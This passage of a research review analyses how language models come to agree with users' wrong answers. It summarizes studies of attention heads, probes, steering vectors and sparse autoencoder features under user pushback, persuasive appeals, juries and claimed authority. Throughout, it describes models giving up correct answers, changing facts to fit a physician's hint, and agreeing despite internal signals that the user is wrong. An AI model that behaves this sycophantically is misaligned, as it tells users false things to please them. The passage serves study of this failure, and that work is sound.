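At least part of the mechanism changed when Chen and colleagues replaced the user's stated alternative with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which suggests no other answer. In Llama, the effects of early heads correlated at only 0.27 with those in the two-turn dialogue, and the top ten heads in each setting had 4 in common. Some heads that had slightly opposed the switch when the user proposed (B) now promoted it.

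After the pushback, probes could still read the original correct answer from several of these heads. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress this answer, which lets another option overtake it. The inference is reasonable, because replacing the heads' output with their output from before the pushback helps restore the answer. But a probe shows only that the answer is present. Measuring whether each head lowers the score of (D) would be a more direct test.

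Pushback overturned 38.6% of the answers demonstrably stored in Llama, 10.7% of those in Mistral and 0.8% of those in Gemma. Mistral also used a largely different set of heads for pushback. Gemma had only 12 usable examples, too few to analyse, so the evidence for a separate mechanism comes from two models.

A model can also suppress an earlier answer without social pressure. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a late head whose output under negation suppresses variants of the original answer, "Red", and promotes words related to black, although the model then answers "Blue". One head can therefore weaken the old answer while others select the new one, as the pushback result also suggests.

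*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also finds that the challenge itself matters, but it finds more overlap between the mechanisms. In Gemma-3, the 32 heads that best predicted sycophancy focused on the later part of the dialogue, including the user's disagreement, while the 32 that predicted it worst spread their attention more evenly.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), the experimenters blocked attention to the user's challenge and to the fixed assistant reply after it, across six adjacent layers. The share of correct answers that the model gave up fell from 0.37 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.36 to 0.01 in Gemma-2-2b. Patching heads that they had already linked to other misleading cues reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma but only 44% in Llama. The paper also reports that a challenge without a reason uses partly different heads in Llama. An overlap of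 4 heads in ten is consistent with this. Pushback probably works through a partly shared mechanism, so "distinct" is too strong a word if it suggests complete separation.

These head-level tests measure an answer the model must give immediately. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) let Qwen models write a reply to the challenge before giving their final answer. With replies of 96 tokens, pushback left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 2.6 points. With 1,024 tokens, it raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 points, because more answers changed from wrong to correct than from correct to wrong. Models that reason at length may also commit to an answer after the prompt ends. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looks for sentences in the written reasoning whose removal moves the model back toward the correct answer. A patch at the last token of the prompt would miss anything that happens at those sentences.

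### Persuasion that reroutes a few heads

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when users argue for a wrong answer. They used 489 factual questions and attached nine appeals to each, three based on logic, three on credibility and three on emotion. The system message told the models to put factual accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user, but the appeals still overturned from 34.0% of correct answers in Gemma-3-12B to 63.4% in OLMo-2-7B.

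In Llama-3-8B, the effect ran mainly through head 24 in layer 17, the same layer where retrieval begins in Llama-3.1. Replacing only this head's output with its output from the run without an appeal raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the next most effective head. Sun and colleagues call the strongest heads "decision heads".

A decision head copies the option it attends to. Its outputs form four clusters, one for each letter, and when persuasion succeeds, the output moves from the correct answer's cluster to that of the user's answer. Sun and colleagues restored only the head's attention weights and left the information at each position unchanged. This recovered 42.1 of the 47.3 points, so persuasion mostly changes where the head attends.

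They approximate the attention score of an option with a product:

score(option) ≈ c × f(option)

Here f is the strength of one particular direction in the vector at the option's position, called the option-routing feature, and c is a positive factor that all options share. The option with the largest f gets the most attention. In one of the paper's questions, the correct answer is Magellan and the appeal supports Columbus. To illustrate with invented numbers, let c be 2, and let f be 1.5 for Magellan and 0.5 for Columbus. Multiplying c by f gives scores of 3 and 1, and if these were the only two options, the softmax would give Magellan 88% of the attention. If the appeal raises Columbus's f to 2, the score for Columbus becomes 4 and that option gets 73% of the attention.

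Directly increasing the feature changed the models' choices, but only when the increase was large. With an increase of eight standard deviations, Llama chose the targeted option 55.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if the increase had no effect. The single direction is therefore an important part of the routing, but probably not all of it.

Earlier heads alter the feature. To find them, Sun and colleagues replaced the name in the appeal with a vague phrase, changing "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" to "A person was a skilled navigator". They then transplanted the outputs of eight upstream heads between the two versions. In Llama, moving the outputs from the named version into the vague one reproduced 72% of the difference in the correct answer's probability, and the reverse reproduced 46%. In Gemma-3 the figures were 12% and 63%, so how well eight heads capture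 the upstream step varies with the model and the direction of the transplant.

Both studies describe early attention heads that read what the user wrote and later heads that retrieve an answer based on it. Chen and colleagues find that the early heads write this signal to the last position, while Sun and colleagues find that they write it to the positions of the answer options. The order of the prompt may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues put the appeal before the options, so the options' vectors can include information from it. In the two-turn dialogues of Chen and colleagues, the opinion comes after the options, and attention heads cannot move information to earlier positions. Swapping the order within one study would test this explanation.

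The decision heads also respond to good evidence. Sun and colleagues took short passages that left a question open and added a sentence that settled it. Copying the output of Llama's decision head from the informative version into the ambiguous one was enough to produce the supported answer in 44.6% of cases. Copying the outputs of the corresponding heads in Qwen3-4B did so in only 6.0% and 1.4% of cases. At least in Llama, the head that an appeal misdirects also helps the model use new information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports a similar overlap for deference to users.

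### The same heads before instruction tuning

Developers produce an assistant such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by further training a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. A base model has no established roles for user and assistant, so they replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)" in the prompts for both models.

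Both groups of heads existed before post-training. The versions of the model before and after post-training shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. Post-training barely changed the late heads' effect, which averaged 0.117 before and 0.118 after for the ten strongest. The effect of the tuned model's ten strongest early heads more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116.

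Picking the heads that are strongest in the tuned model could exaggerate the growth, but the same selection produced no growth among the late heads. The increase was smaller across all early heads, where effects in the tuned model were about 1.33 times those in the base model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* reaches the same general conclusion, that pretraining builds the mechanism and post-training adjusts it.

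A base model, which has never been rewarded for approval, already gives weight to an answer asserted in its prompt, and it does so through many of the same attention heads as the post-trained model. This weakens the idea that rewards for approval create factual sycophancy from nothing. Post-training makes these heads more influential, but it includes both training to follow instructions and rewards based on human ratings. Comparing only the base and final versions cannot show which of the two is responsible for the increase.

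## Whether the correct answer survives inside the model

A user's opinion doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase stored knowledge. If the user deleted the opinion and asked again, Llama would answer helium. But the correct answer may be missing from the vectors the model computes while the opinion is in the prompt, and the word "override" doesn't specify whether it is.

### Four readings of "override"

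Suppose again that (D) is correct and the user proposes (B). The correct answer might never form at the last position, because the opinion changes which option the later heads retrieve. It might form there before later layers overwrite it. It might last to the output but rank second to (B). Or the vector at that position might still contain information that identifies (D), which a classifier can decode but no later layer uses.

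| Reading | Probe trained on opinion runs to find the correct letter | Logit lens | Selective patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never formed | Fails at every layer | (D) never rises above (A) and (C) | Removing the opinion before retrieval restores (D), but removing the push toward (B) afterwards does not |
| Overwritten | Works in middle layers, then fails | (D) leads, then falls behind | Disabling the heads that overwrite (D) restores it |
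| Outvoted | Works up to the last layer | (D) stays above (A) and (C) but below (B) | Removing the push toward (B), even late, lets (D) win |
| Unused | Works | (D) is no higher than (A) and (C) | Changing what the probe reads leaves the answer the same |

Copying the whole late vector from the plain run can't separate these readings, because it restores (D) in every case.

In earlier evidence, late layers overwrote better answers when the prompt contained false labels. When the prompt stated an opinion, the correct answer never gained a clear lead, which fits the reading that it never formed. Chen and colleagues test this more selectively by setting the opinion heads to zero. This restores many correct answers, although a zero contains no information about helium. Later heads must therefore still have the information they need to retrieve the answer, in other positions in the prompt and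 in the weights, even though the answer doesn't form at the last position.

### Heads that respond to false claims

A model could also encode that the user is wrong without encoding the right answer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) looked for signs of this in twelve open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey gave each model two tasks built from different trivia questions. In one, a user stated a correct or incorrect answer and asked, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model had to judge whether a statement was true or false, with no user opinion attached. For each attention head, Pandey averaged the outputs for false claims and for true claims, then measured the length of the difference:

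importance = ‖W_O (v̄_false − v̄_true)‖

Here v̄ is the head's average output, and W_O is the matrix that converts this output into the vector the head adds to the residual stream. A head that adds the same vector on average for true and false claims scores 0.

Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads. The 15 highest-scoring heads on each task had 13 in common, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In seven models, Pandey also compared the user task with prompts that told the model to lie, and found an overlap of 25% to 74%. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, Pandey also patched individual connections between heads. The connections' effects on the different tasks correlated at 0.97 or higher.

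Pandey then set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements went from 69% to 70%.

This is the main evidence that the model detects the error and agrees anyway. Some heads consistently separate false opinions from true ones, which should not happen if Gemma could not distinguish them. Silencing the shared heads increased agreement, so they had been suppressing it rather than producing it. According to Pandey, a model agrees with a false opinion when this error signal is present but something else outweighs it. This is the "outvoted" reading applied to a signal that hydrogen is wrong, though that signal need not identify helium as the answer.

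The signal also seems to survive training that makes models less sycophantic. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the same base weights, but the older model agreed with wrong opinions 39% of the time and the newer one 3.5%. The overlap fell only slightly, from 57 of the top 72 heads to 51. Pandey also trained two smaller models to contradict mistaken users. Agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but probes trained on the user task still separated true from false statements about as well as before.

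The tasks also share features, which are the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. Pandey compared the 100 features most involved in each task in four models and found 21 to 41 in common, depending on the model and layer. The highest count came from Llama-3.1-8B, where chance would give fewer than one. But in that model the user task also shared 24 of its 100 features with a task about whether film reviews were positive or negative, so part of the overlap reflects evaluation in general, not the detection of falsehood.

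### Doubts about "noticed but agreed anyway"

Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found these heads by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions, so they "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion". Both of Pandey's user prompts contain an opinion, so subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever marks the presence of an opinion and leaves what depends on its truth. The objection is a good reason not to treat Pandey's heads as the ones that bring in the opinion. But it doesn't count against the claim that the model registers the error, because that claim requires a truth signal.

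A bigger problem is that the averages cover every prompt with a wrong opinion, including the 72% where Gemma-2-2B resisted that opinion before the intervention. The signal could come mostly from that 72% and be weak or absent when the model agrees with the user.

Pandey uses the logit lens to compare runs where the model resisted the user with runs where it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between the two groups is largest before the final layer and then shrinks. In Llama-3.1-70B, it peaks only at the last layer. Pandey interprets an early peak as a correct judgement that later layers override. But the gap shows only that the model leaned further toward disagreement in the runs where it eventually disagreed. The model may never have leaned that way in the runs where it agreed.

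Some of the agreement may reflect ignorance rather than sycophancy. Pandey describes no check that the model could answer each question without a user's opinion in the prompt. Gemma misjudged 31% of isolated statements, so ignorance could explain much of its 28% agreement with wrong opinions. Ignorance can't easily explain why agreement rose to 81% when the shared heads were silenced, since accuracy on isolated statements held steady. If the model relied on these heads to detect falsehood, silencing them should have made it worse at judging statements. Other components can apparently detect falsehood, and the shared heads may matter mostly for turning a judgement into disagreement.

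The direction of the effect also varies between models. Silencing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, from a starting rate of 100%. Its accuracy on isolated statements was 50% before and after, which is what guessing would give on a balanced set. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, but removing the whole sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points. The overlap between tasks is well supported across twelve models, but the evidence that the signal restrains agreement is much narrower and is clearest in Gemma-2-2B.

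### When the vector points to the wrong letter

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested what happens to the correct letter when a model is given a wrong answer. They used 400 multiple-choice humanities questions from MMLU on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the correct letter a probability above 0.8 in the plain prompt. The model then received a wrong answer from an insistent user, from a jury of three other language models, or from a simulated tool that returned the jury's replies.

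The paper introduces its main measure, "yield", as the rate at which answers flip, but the appendix defines it using a classifier fitted to vectors from plain runs at layer 25. A question counts toward the yield if its vector under pressure is closer to the centre for the wrong letter than to the centre for the correct one. A vector that indicated neither letter could fall on either side, so a yield of 44% doesn't mean that the user changed 44% of the answers.

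They also trained a four-way probe on the plain runs and applied it, unchanged, to the runs under pressure. The table shows the probe's accuracy at the final layer.

| Source of the wrong answer | Yield | Accuracy of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct user assertion | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| User assertion padded to the jury's length | 45.5% | 39.8% |
| Three unnamed perspectives, no statement of consensus | 35.75% | 63.0% |
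| Three named models, quoted in the user's message | 75.75% | 18.75% |
| The same jury, placed in the assistant's earlier turns | 97.75% | 1.5% |
| Tool-role jury with persuasive arguments | 98.0% | 0.75% |
| Tool-role jury with weak arguments | 99.75% | 0.5% |

The jury figures may be slightly low because about one in five of the persuasive arguments accidentally supported the correct answer. Excluding the affected questions raises the yield for named models to 85.2%.

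With the weak tool-role jury, the frozen probe found the correct letter on only 2 of 400 questions. If the pressure had only erased the answer, the probe would have found it by chance on about 100. Accuracy this far below chance means that the vectors consistently point to some other letter. This would happen if they encoded the jury's letter, which is always wrong, the way plain-run vectors encode the correct one.

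The model may still represent the correct letter despite this result. The probe outputs only its top choice, so (D) could still rank second. The probe also uses only the directions that held the answer in plain runs, and a new probe trained on runs with pressure might find (D) elsewhere.

The evidence is less clear for a direct user assertion, the case closest to ordinary sycophancy. Probe accuracy there was 35.5%, above the 25% expected by chance. The correct letter might be intact on 35.5% of questions and redirected on the rest. It might equally be intact on 14% and scrambled on the other 86%, where the probe would still be right a quarter of the time. The strong evidence for redirection comes from the jury and tool cases.

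Kumarappan and Mujoo used patching to find where the jury takes effect, copying vectors from plain runs into runs with the named jury. Patching at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. The correct answer began to regain its lost probability at layer 14, and patching from layer 18 onward restored about 97% of it. Attention outputs accounted for the effect within this range, while MLP outputs had no detectable role. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern at the same layers.

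In the lens, the jury's answer overtook the correct one at about layer 17. Chen and colleagues found that no answer becomes readable before that layer, even in plain runs, so a correct answer would have few layers in which to form and then be overwritten. Together, the two studies suggest that the correct answer never formed at the last position.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried to remove the pressure's effect from later layers. On 50 questions, they took the 100 sparse autoencoder features that had changed most at layer 19 and reset them to their averages from plain runs. The probability of the jury's answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but that of the correct answer rose by only 3.5. Most of the effect came from restoring features that the jury had weakened. From this they conclude that pressure suppresses ordinary reasoning instead of activating a special sycophancy circuit. Subtracting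 the average difference between pressured and plain vectors at layer 25 similarly lowered the probability of the jury's answer by 32.5 points and raised that of the correct answer by 10.5.

If the correct answer had been a close runner-up, it should have gained more than this, so the result is mild evidence against the "outvoted" explanation. These interventions use averages over many questions, which don't specify whether the answer to a particular question is (A) or (D), so they could not restore a missing answer.

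The correct answer can also survive because someone in the prompt supports it. When one of the three named models argued for it, the yield rate fell from 75.75% to 5.25%. Copying vectors at layers 14 to 18 from these runs into runs with a unanimous jury worked 73% as well as copying them from plain runs.

The model seems better able to resist a single user's opinion when it can recall the answer. It yielded to direct assertions 34% of the time on biology questions that mostly require recall, and 65.5% of the time on science questions that involve calculation. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that the model can check a claim more easily against a remembered fact than against an answer it has to work out.

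They also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in four families, on the same questions. The base model's yield was at least as high in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the two exceptions were both Mistral. When the jury appeared in the assistant's earlier turns, Qwen2.5-7B had a yield of 92.0% before tuning and 37.9% after. This kind of redirection therefore doesn't require training on human approval. However, all twelve comparisons used juries rather than a lone user's assertion, so they don't measure how much such training adds to sycophancy toward users.

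### How far a truth direction extends

If models represent truth and falsehood the same way everywhere, a probe trained on plain facts should also flag a sycophantic answer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained linear probes on statements covering five kinds of truth: empirical, logical, ethical, truth by definition (such as "A triangle has three sides") and truth in fiction (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor").

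To test sycophancy, researchers asked the model science questions without any opinion and treated its reply as its belief. They then added a biography in which the user claimed expertise, along with the user's opinion about the answer. They counted a reply as a sycophantic lie if the model switched to the user's answer. They paired each lie with a case that had the same question and biography but a different opinion, and in which the model kept its original answer.

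The study scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others, but they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, including sycophancy. So a single direction can cover both facts and sycophancy, but training on facts alone doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions of varying generality, some shared by many domains and others specific to one.

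Post-training makes a model's representation of sycophancy less similar to its representations of other kinds of truth. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 in that of Llama-8B.

Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-8B along the directions they had found, using factual questions. Most domain-specific directions slightly increased the correct answer's lead over a wrong one, by 0.05 in log-probability on average. The general direction reduced that lead by 0.07. This fits the "unused" reading, in which a classifier can decode a property that the model doesn't rely on to answer truthfully. The effects are small, though, and the questions included no user opinion for the model to agree with.

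Pandey reports better transfer in the opposite direction. Probes trained on user opinions separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey says the results differ from those of Ying and colleagues because fully trained probes pick up details of their own task, while a simple difference of averages keeps what the tasks share. But according to the appendix, the probes behind these scores were logistic regressions on the residual stream, the same type Ying and colleagues used.

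The two studies probably disagree because they measure different things. Pandey's probes read the end of the prompt, before any reply, and the label is whether the user's claim is false. Ying and colleagues read the reply, and the label is whether the model abandoned its earlier answer. A model could encode that the user is wrong without also encoding that its own sycophantic reply is false.

### Why "the model knows" claims too much

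Researchers had already noticed that probes sometimes judge statements more accurately than a model's outputs do, and some concluded that models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked in *Cognitive Dissonance* whether such disagreements could have other causes.

A probe learns whatever pattern predicts the labels researchers supply, which could be truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as how familiar a claim is. Even if the probe does detect truth, its success shows only that the information is present in the model. In the everyday sense, a person who knows that the answer is helium can also act on that knowledge. To show something comparable in a model, researchers would have to find the signal in runs where the model agrees with the user's wrong answer, change the signal, and see the answer change as a result.

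Pandey came closest to this in Gemma-2-2B, but did not isolate the runs in which the model agreed. The paper uses "lying" to mean a linear signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about conscious knowledge or intent, although its title implies more than that definition.

Work on lie detection gives another reason for caution. *Did you lie?* compares four detectors, including two probes of internal vectors. The detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. When the researchers trained 13 models to lie, every detector that relied on internal vectors or output probabilities did much worse. Sycophancy is closer to the trained case, since nobody tells the model to give a false answer.

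## Who speaks and what kind of agreement is at stake

Most of the experiments described so far involve a user with no special authority and a question with a known answer. The internal shift could differ when the wrong answer comes from an authority, or when the user wants agreement with a political view or praise for a poem.

### A physician and a first-year student

Joswin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it questions from US medical licensing exams. After the answer options, they added a line such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". The person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and all four gave the same wrong answer.

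Accuracy fell as the speaker's rank rose. With the physician's hint, it was 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma. The baseline is unclear, because the paper says the models answer these questions correctly without a hint but also reports a baseline of roughly 60%. Llama lost about three quarters of its correct answers if the baseline is 60%, and 85% if it is 100%.

Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to find the first layer from which the physician's wrong answer stays ahead of the correct one by at least 0.05 in probability. This is layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. In Llama, answer retrieval also begins at layer 17, so an authority's hint seems to take effect at the same late step as a user's opinion. The wrong answer did not overtake the correct one when a lower-ranking person endorsed it. But these logit-lens results cover only questions on which the physician's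 hint changed the answer, which exaggerates the contrast with the other speakers in a way the accuracy figures do not.

Joswin and colleagues conclude that authority erases the correct answer. They trained probes on runs without a hint to read the correct letter, then applied them to runs with the physician's hint. On the questions where Gemma changed its answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05. As in the jury experiments, a score so far below chance shows only that the vector now encodes the wrong letter, and the correct answer could still be encoded elsewhere in it.

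One of the paper's own examples counts against complete erasure of the model's knowledge. Gemma reasoned step by step about a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis and correctly wrote that the urine would have low bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's option, which listed high bicarbonate. In another example, however, Qwen changed the medical facts, attributing a caramel-like odour to the wrong disease to fit the physician's answer.

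They also tried to transfer the effect of the hint. For each question, they subtracted the last position's vector without the hint from the vector with it, and added the difference to the run without a hint. This produced the hinted answer in 63 to 82% of cases, while the average difference across questions worked in at most 7%. They take this to rule out simple steering against authority. But adding a question's own difference just recreates the vector from the hinted run:

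h_baseline + (h_physician − h_baseline) = h_physician

The first result is therefore ordinary activation patching at a layer where the wrong answer already leads. The average could hardly have worked, because the hints named different letters on different questions and the run without a hint named none. A better test took runs with the student's hint, which do name a letter, and added the average difference between physician and student. This also had almost no effect, but the layer may have been too late to change which answer the model retrieved.

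### Claimed and attributed expertise

Wang and colleagues found that users' claims about their own expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4%. Joswin and colleagues offer three explanations for why their own results differed: the earlier descriptions conveyed skill without an institutional rank, the claimed fields of expertise often didn't match the questions, and users made the claims about themselves, which anyone can do.

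A ceiling effect could explain why expertise mattered little for Falcon-7B, which agreed with about 90% of wrong opinions, but it is a poor explanation for Llama and Qwen, which agreed with fewer than half. Wang and colleagues' third-person results support the explanation based on who makes the claim. In those tests, expertise did affect Llama's and Qwen's answers, even though the descriptions were similar and the fields still didn't match. The larger effect in the medical study could come from the credentials, the matching fields or the different questions.

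*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compares a wrong answer from "the verified source" with the same answer from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure". In GPT-OSS-20B, the source's answer raised the rate of wrong answers by 79.3 percentage points and the user's raised it by 20.8. The difference was similarly large in Gemma-4 but small in Qwen3.5-27B, where the user's effect was 85% of the source's. The two wordings also differ in certainty, and "verified" implies that someone has checked the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the speaker's identity.

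Kumar and Chopra then calculated one direction for the source's endorsement and another for the user's. They removed each from the residual stream and measured how much agreement with the wrong answer changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with source | Change in agreement with user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
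| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The source and user directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, yet removing each one had a different effect. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both contain a large shared signal that somebody has endorsed an answer, plus a smaller part that depends on the speaker. They present this as an interpretation because they did not isolate the shared signal. The effects were not fully separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. In two other models, they could not separate the effects or control them reliably.

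*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers as the medical experiment, suggests that models respond unevenly to rank. It tested eleven models on medical, legal and mathematical questions. On one medical dataset, wrong hints lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B by 1.9 points when they came from a first-year student, 3.3 from a third-year student, 9.3 from a resident and 35.6 from a physician. Most of the effect appeared between resident and physician. A correct hint from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points, while the same hint from a first-year student lowered it by 12.7.

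Comparisons with a prompt with no hint can be misleading. On algebra questions, a wrong hint raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-14B by 18.5 points when it came from a high-school student and by 11.4 when it came from a professor. A wrong hint is unlikely to have helped the model with the algebra itself, so adding a hint probably also changed how the model handled the question format.

Attributed authority can strongly increase the shift. This is consistent with the finding that self-claimed expertise has little effect. To find out which difference matters most, researchers would need to give the same medical credential to the user and to a third party, and test the model with each on questions that do and don't match the credential.

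### A date, a political view and a poem

A model shows factual sycophancy when it repeats a user's false claim instead of a fact it has stored. For example, it may answer that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969 when the prompt includes no user opinion, but answer 1968 when the user says the landing was in 1968.

Suppose the user says that voting should be compulsory. A model that usually takes a neutral position may endorse the user's view under pressure. This is opinion sycophancy, but the model has no stored fact that makes either position correct. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) measures opinion sycophancy on philosophical questions by comparing the log-probability of the answer that matches the user's view with that of the alternative. As with facts, an answer that matches the user's view does not by itself establish sycophancy.

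Finally, suppose a user shares a weak poem and the model calls it brilliant. The model may be able to identify the clichés and broken metre, and it might criticise the same poem if a stranger had written it. But "brilliant" is a judgement of quality, so there is no single correct answer stored in the weights for the praise to override. Praise can also accompany a correct answer, as when a model compliments the user before giving the right date.

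### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether agreement and praise share one internal direction. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could answer on its own. Repeating a user's false claim, such as "18 − 12 = 5", counted as sycophantic agreement, and repeating a true one counted as genuine agreement. They made the praise examples by adding compliments to the replies.

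In Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with cosines below 0.2. This suggests that the early layers represent agreement in general, and that later layers separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones.

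Steering mostly changed the behaviour it targeted. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest average change in another behaviour was 1.0 point. Steering praise in Llama-3.1-8B was less selective, changing praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

Pushing along the direction for sycophantic agreement barely changed genuine agreement in Qwen3-30B, which supports the claim that the direction specifically affects deference to false claims. Because the examples include the model's reply, the direction could partly mark that the reply is false. If it did, pushing along it should also have made the model contradict users who were right.

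The separation between the behaviours was weaker on harder material. On questions about common misconceptions, steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others. In multi-turn dialogues, steering sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give way 0.26 turns earlier, while steering genuine agreement made it give way 0.02 turns earlier. However, both increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

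Vennemeyer and colleagues count any exaggerated compliment to the user as sycophantic praise, whether or not the user deserves it. Their result therefore concerns flattering language and doesn't establish how a model represents an inflated judgement of, say, a poem. Establishing that would require comparing the model's assessments of the same poem when it is attributed to different authors.

### From facts to opinions

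*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared factual and opinion sycophancy. In each conversation, the user made a false claim or expressed a strong opinion, and a scripted assistant reply disagreed. The user then pushed back with a phrase such as "That's not correct." Gemma-3-12B-IT or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 judged whether that reply gave in to the user.

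They trained probes on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on both, then did the same with steering vectors. The probe scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance. The steering columns give the range over which each vector moved the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophancy tested | Probe trained on same kind | Probe trained on other kind | Steering with same kind | Steering with other kind |
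|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 | 19 |

Transfer was nearly complete in Gemma and much weaker in Llama. The cosine between the two steering vectors was consistent with this, at 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way, while Llama represents them more distinctly.

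Shared wording could explain some of Gemma's overlap. The probes use the vector at the end of the finished reply, after any phrase such as "You are absolutely right". A classifier given only the text scored 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy in Gemma, almost as high as the probes. In Llama it scored 0.88 and 0.84, so the probes added more there. Steering provides stronger evidence because it changed what the models did, but a vector that promotes stock apologies could also transfer between the two kinds of sycophancy.

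The factual examples also meet a looser standard than this report's definition of factual sycophancy. GPT-5-mini wrote the first correction, and Baez and colleagues don't report checking whether Gemma or Llama knew the answer, so the models may sometimes have yielded because they didn't know it. Pushback also relies on partly different attention heads than a stated alternative does, so these transfer figures may not apply to a single opinion prompt.

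### What a factual fix can cover

A higher score on factual questions doesn't show whether a fix reduces sycophancy about opinions or creative work. Researchers can judge a fix for the Moon landing question by whether the model answers 1969 again. The compulsory voting question has no correct answer to restore, so they have to test whether the model's position still follows the user's. For the poem, they could compare the reviews the model gives to the supposed author and to a stranger.

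The steering results also suggest that a fix for one kind of sycophancy may not work for another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the factual vector moved opinion sycophancy over a range of 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion vector. Applying both vectors with separately chosen strengths lowered opinion sycophancy to 7% and factual sycophancy to 9%, while one combined vector lowered them to 14% and 11%. Gemma-3-12B may need only one vector for facts and opinions, but Baez and colleagues did not test praise.

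A model can also seem less sycophantic about opinions simply because it disagrees more often. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured agreement with both sides of each issue. Steering reduced agreement with opposing opinions by 92% and 75%, but also reduced agreement with correct factual claims by 20%. Agreement with incorrect factual claims was already near zero, so the experiment could not show whether steering reduces factual sycophancy.

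## What sparse autoencoder features show about sycophancy

A steering vector for sycophancy averages over many examples, so it can mix deference to the user with anything else those examples share, such as an apologetic tone. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate such mixtures. An SAE is a small network trained separately on a model's internal vectors. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a very large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as chemistry or a user's stated opinion. In 2024 Anthropic reported a feature for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying it made the model flatter its user extravagantly.

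### Taking a vector apart

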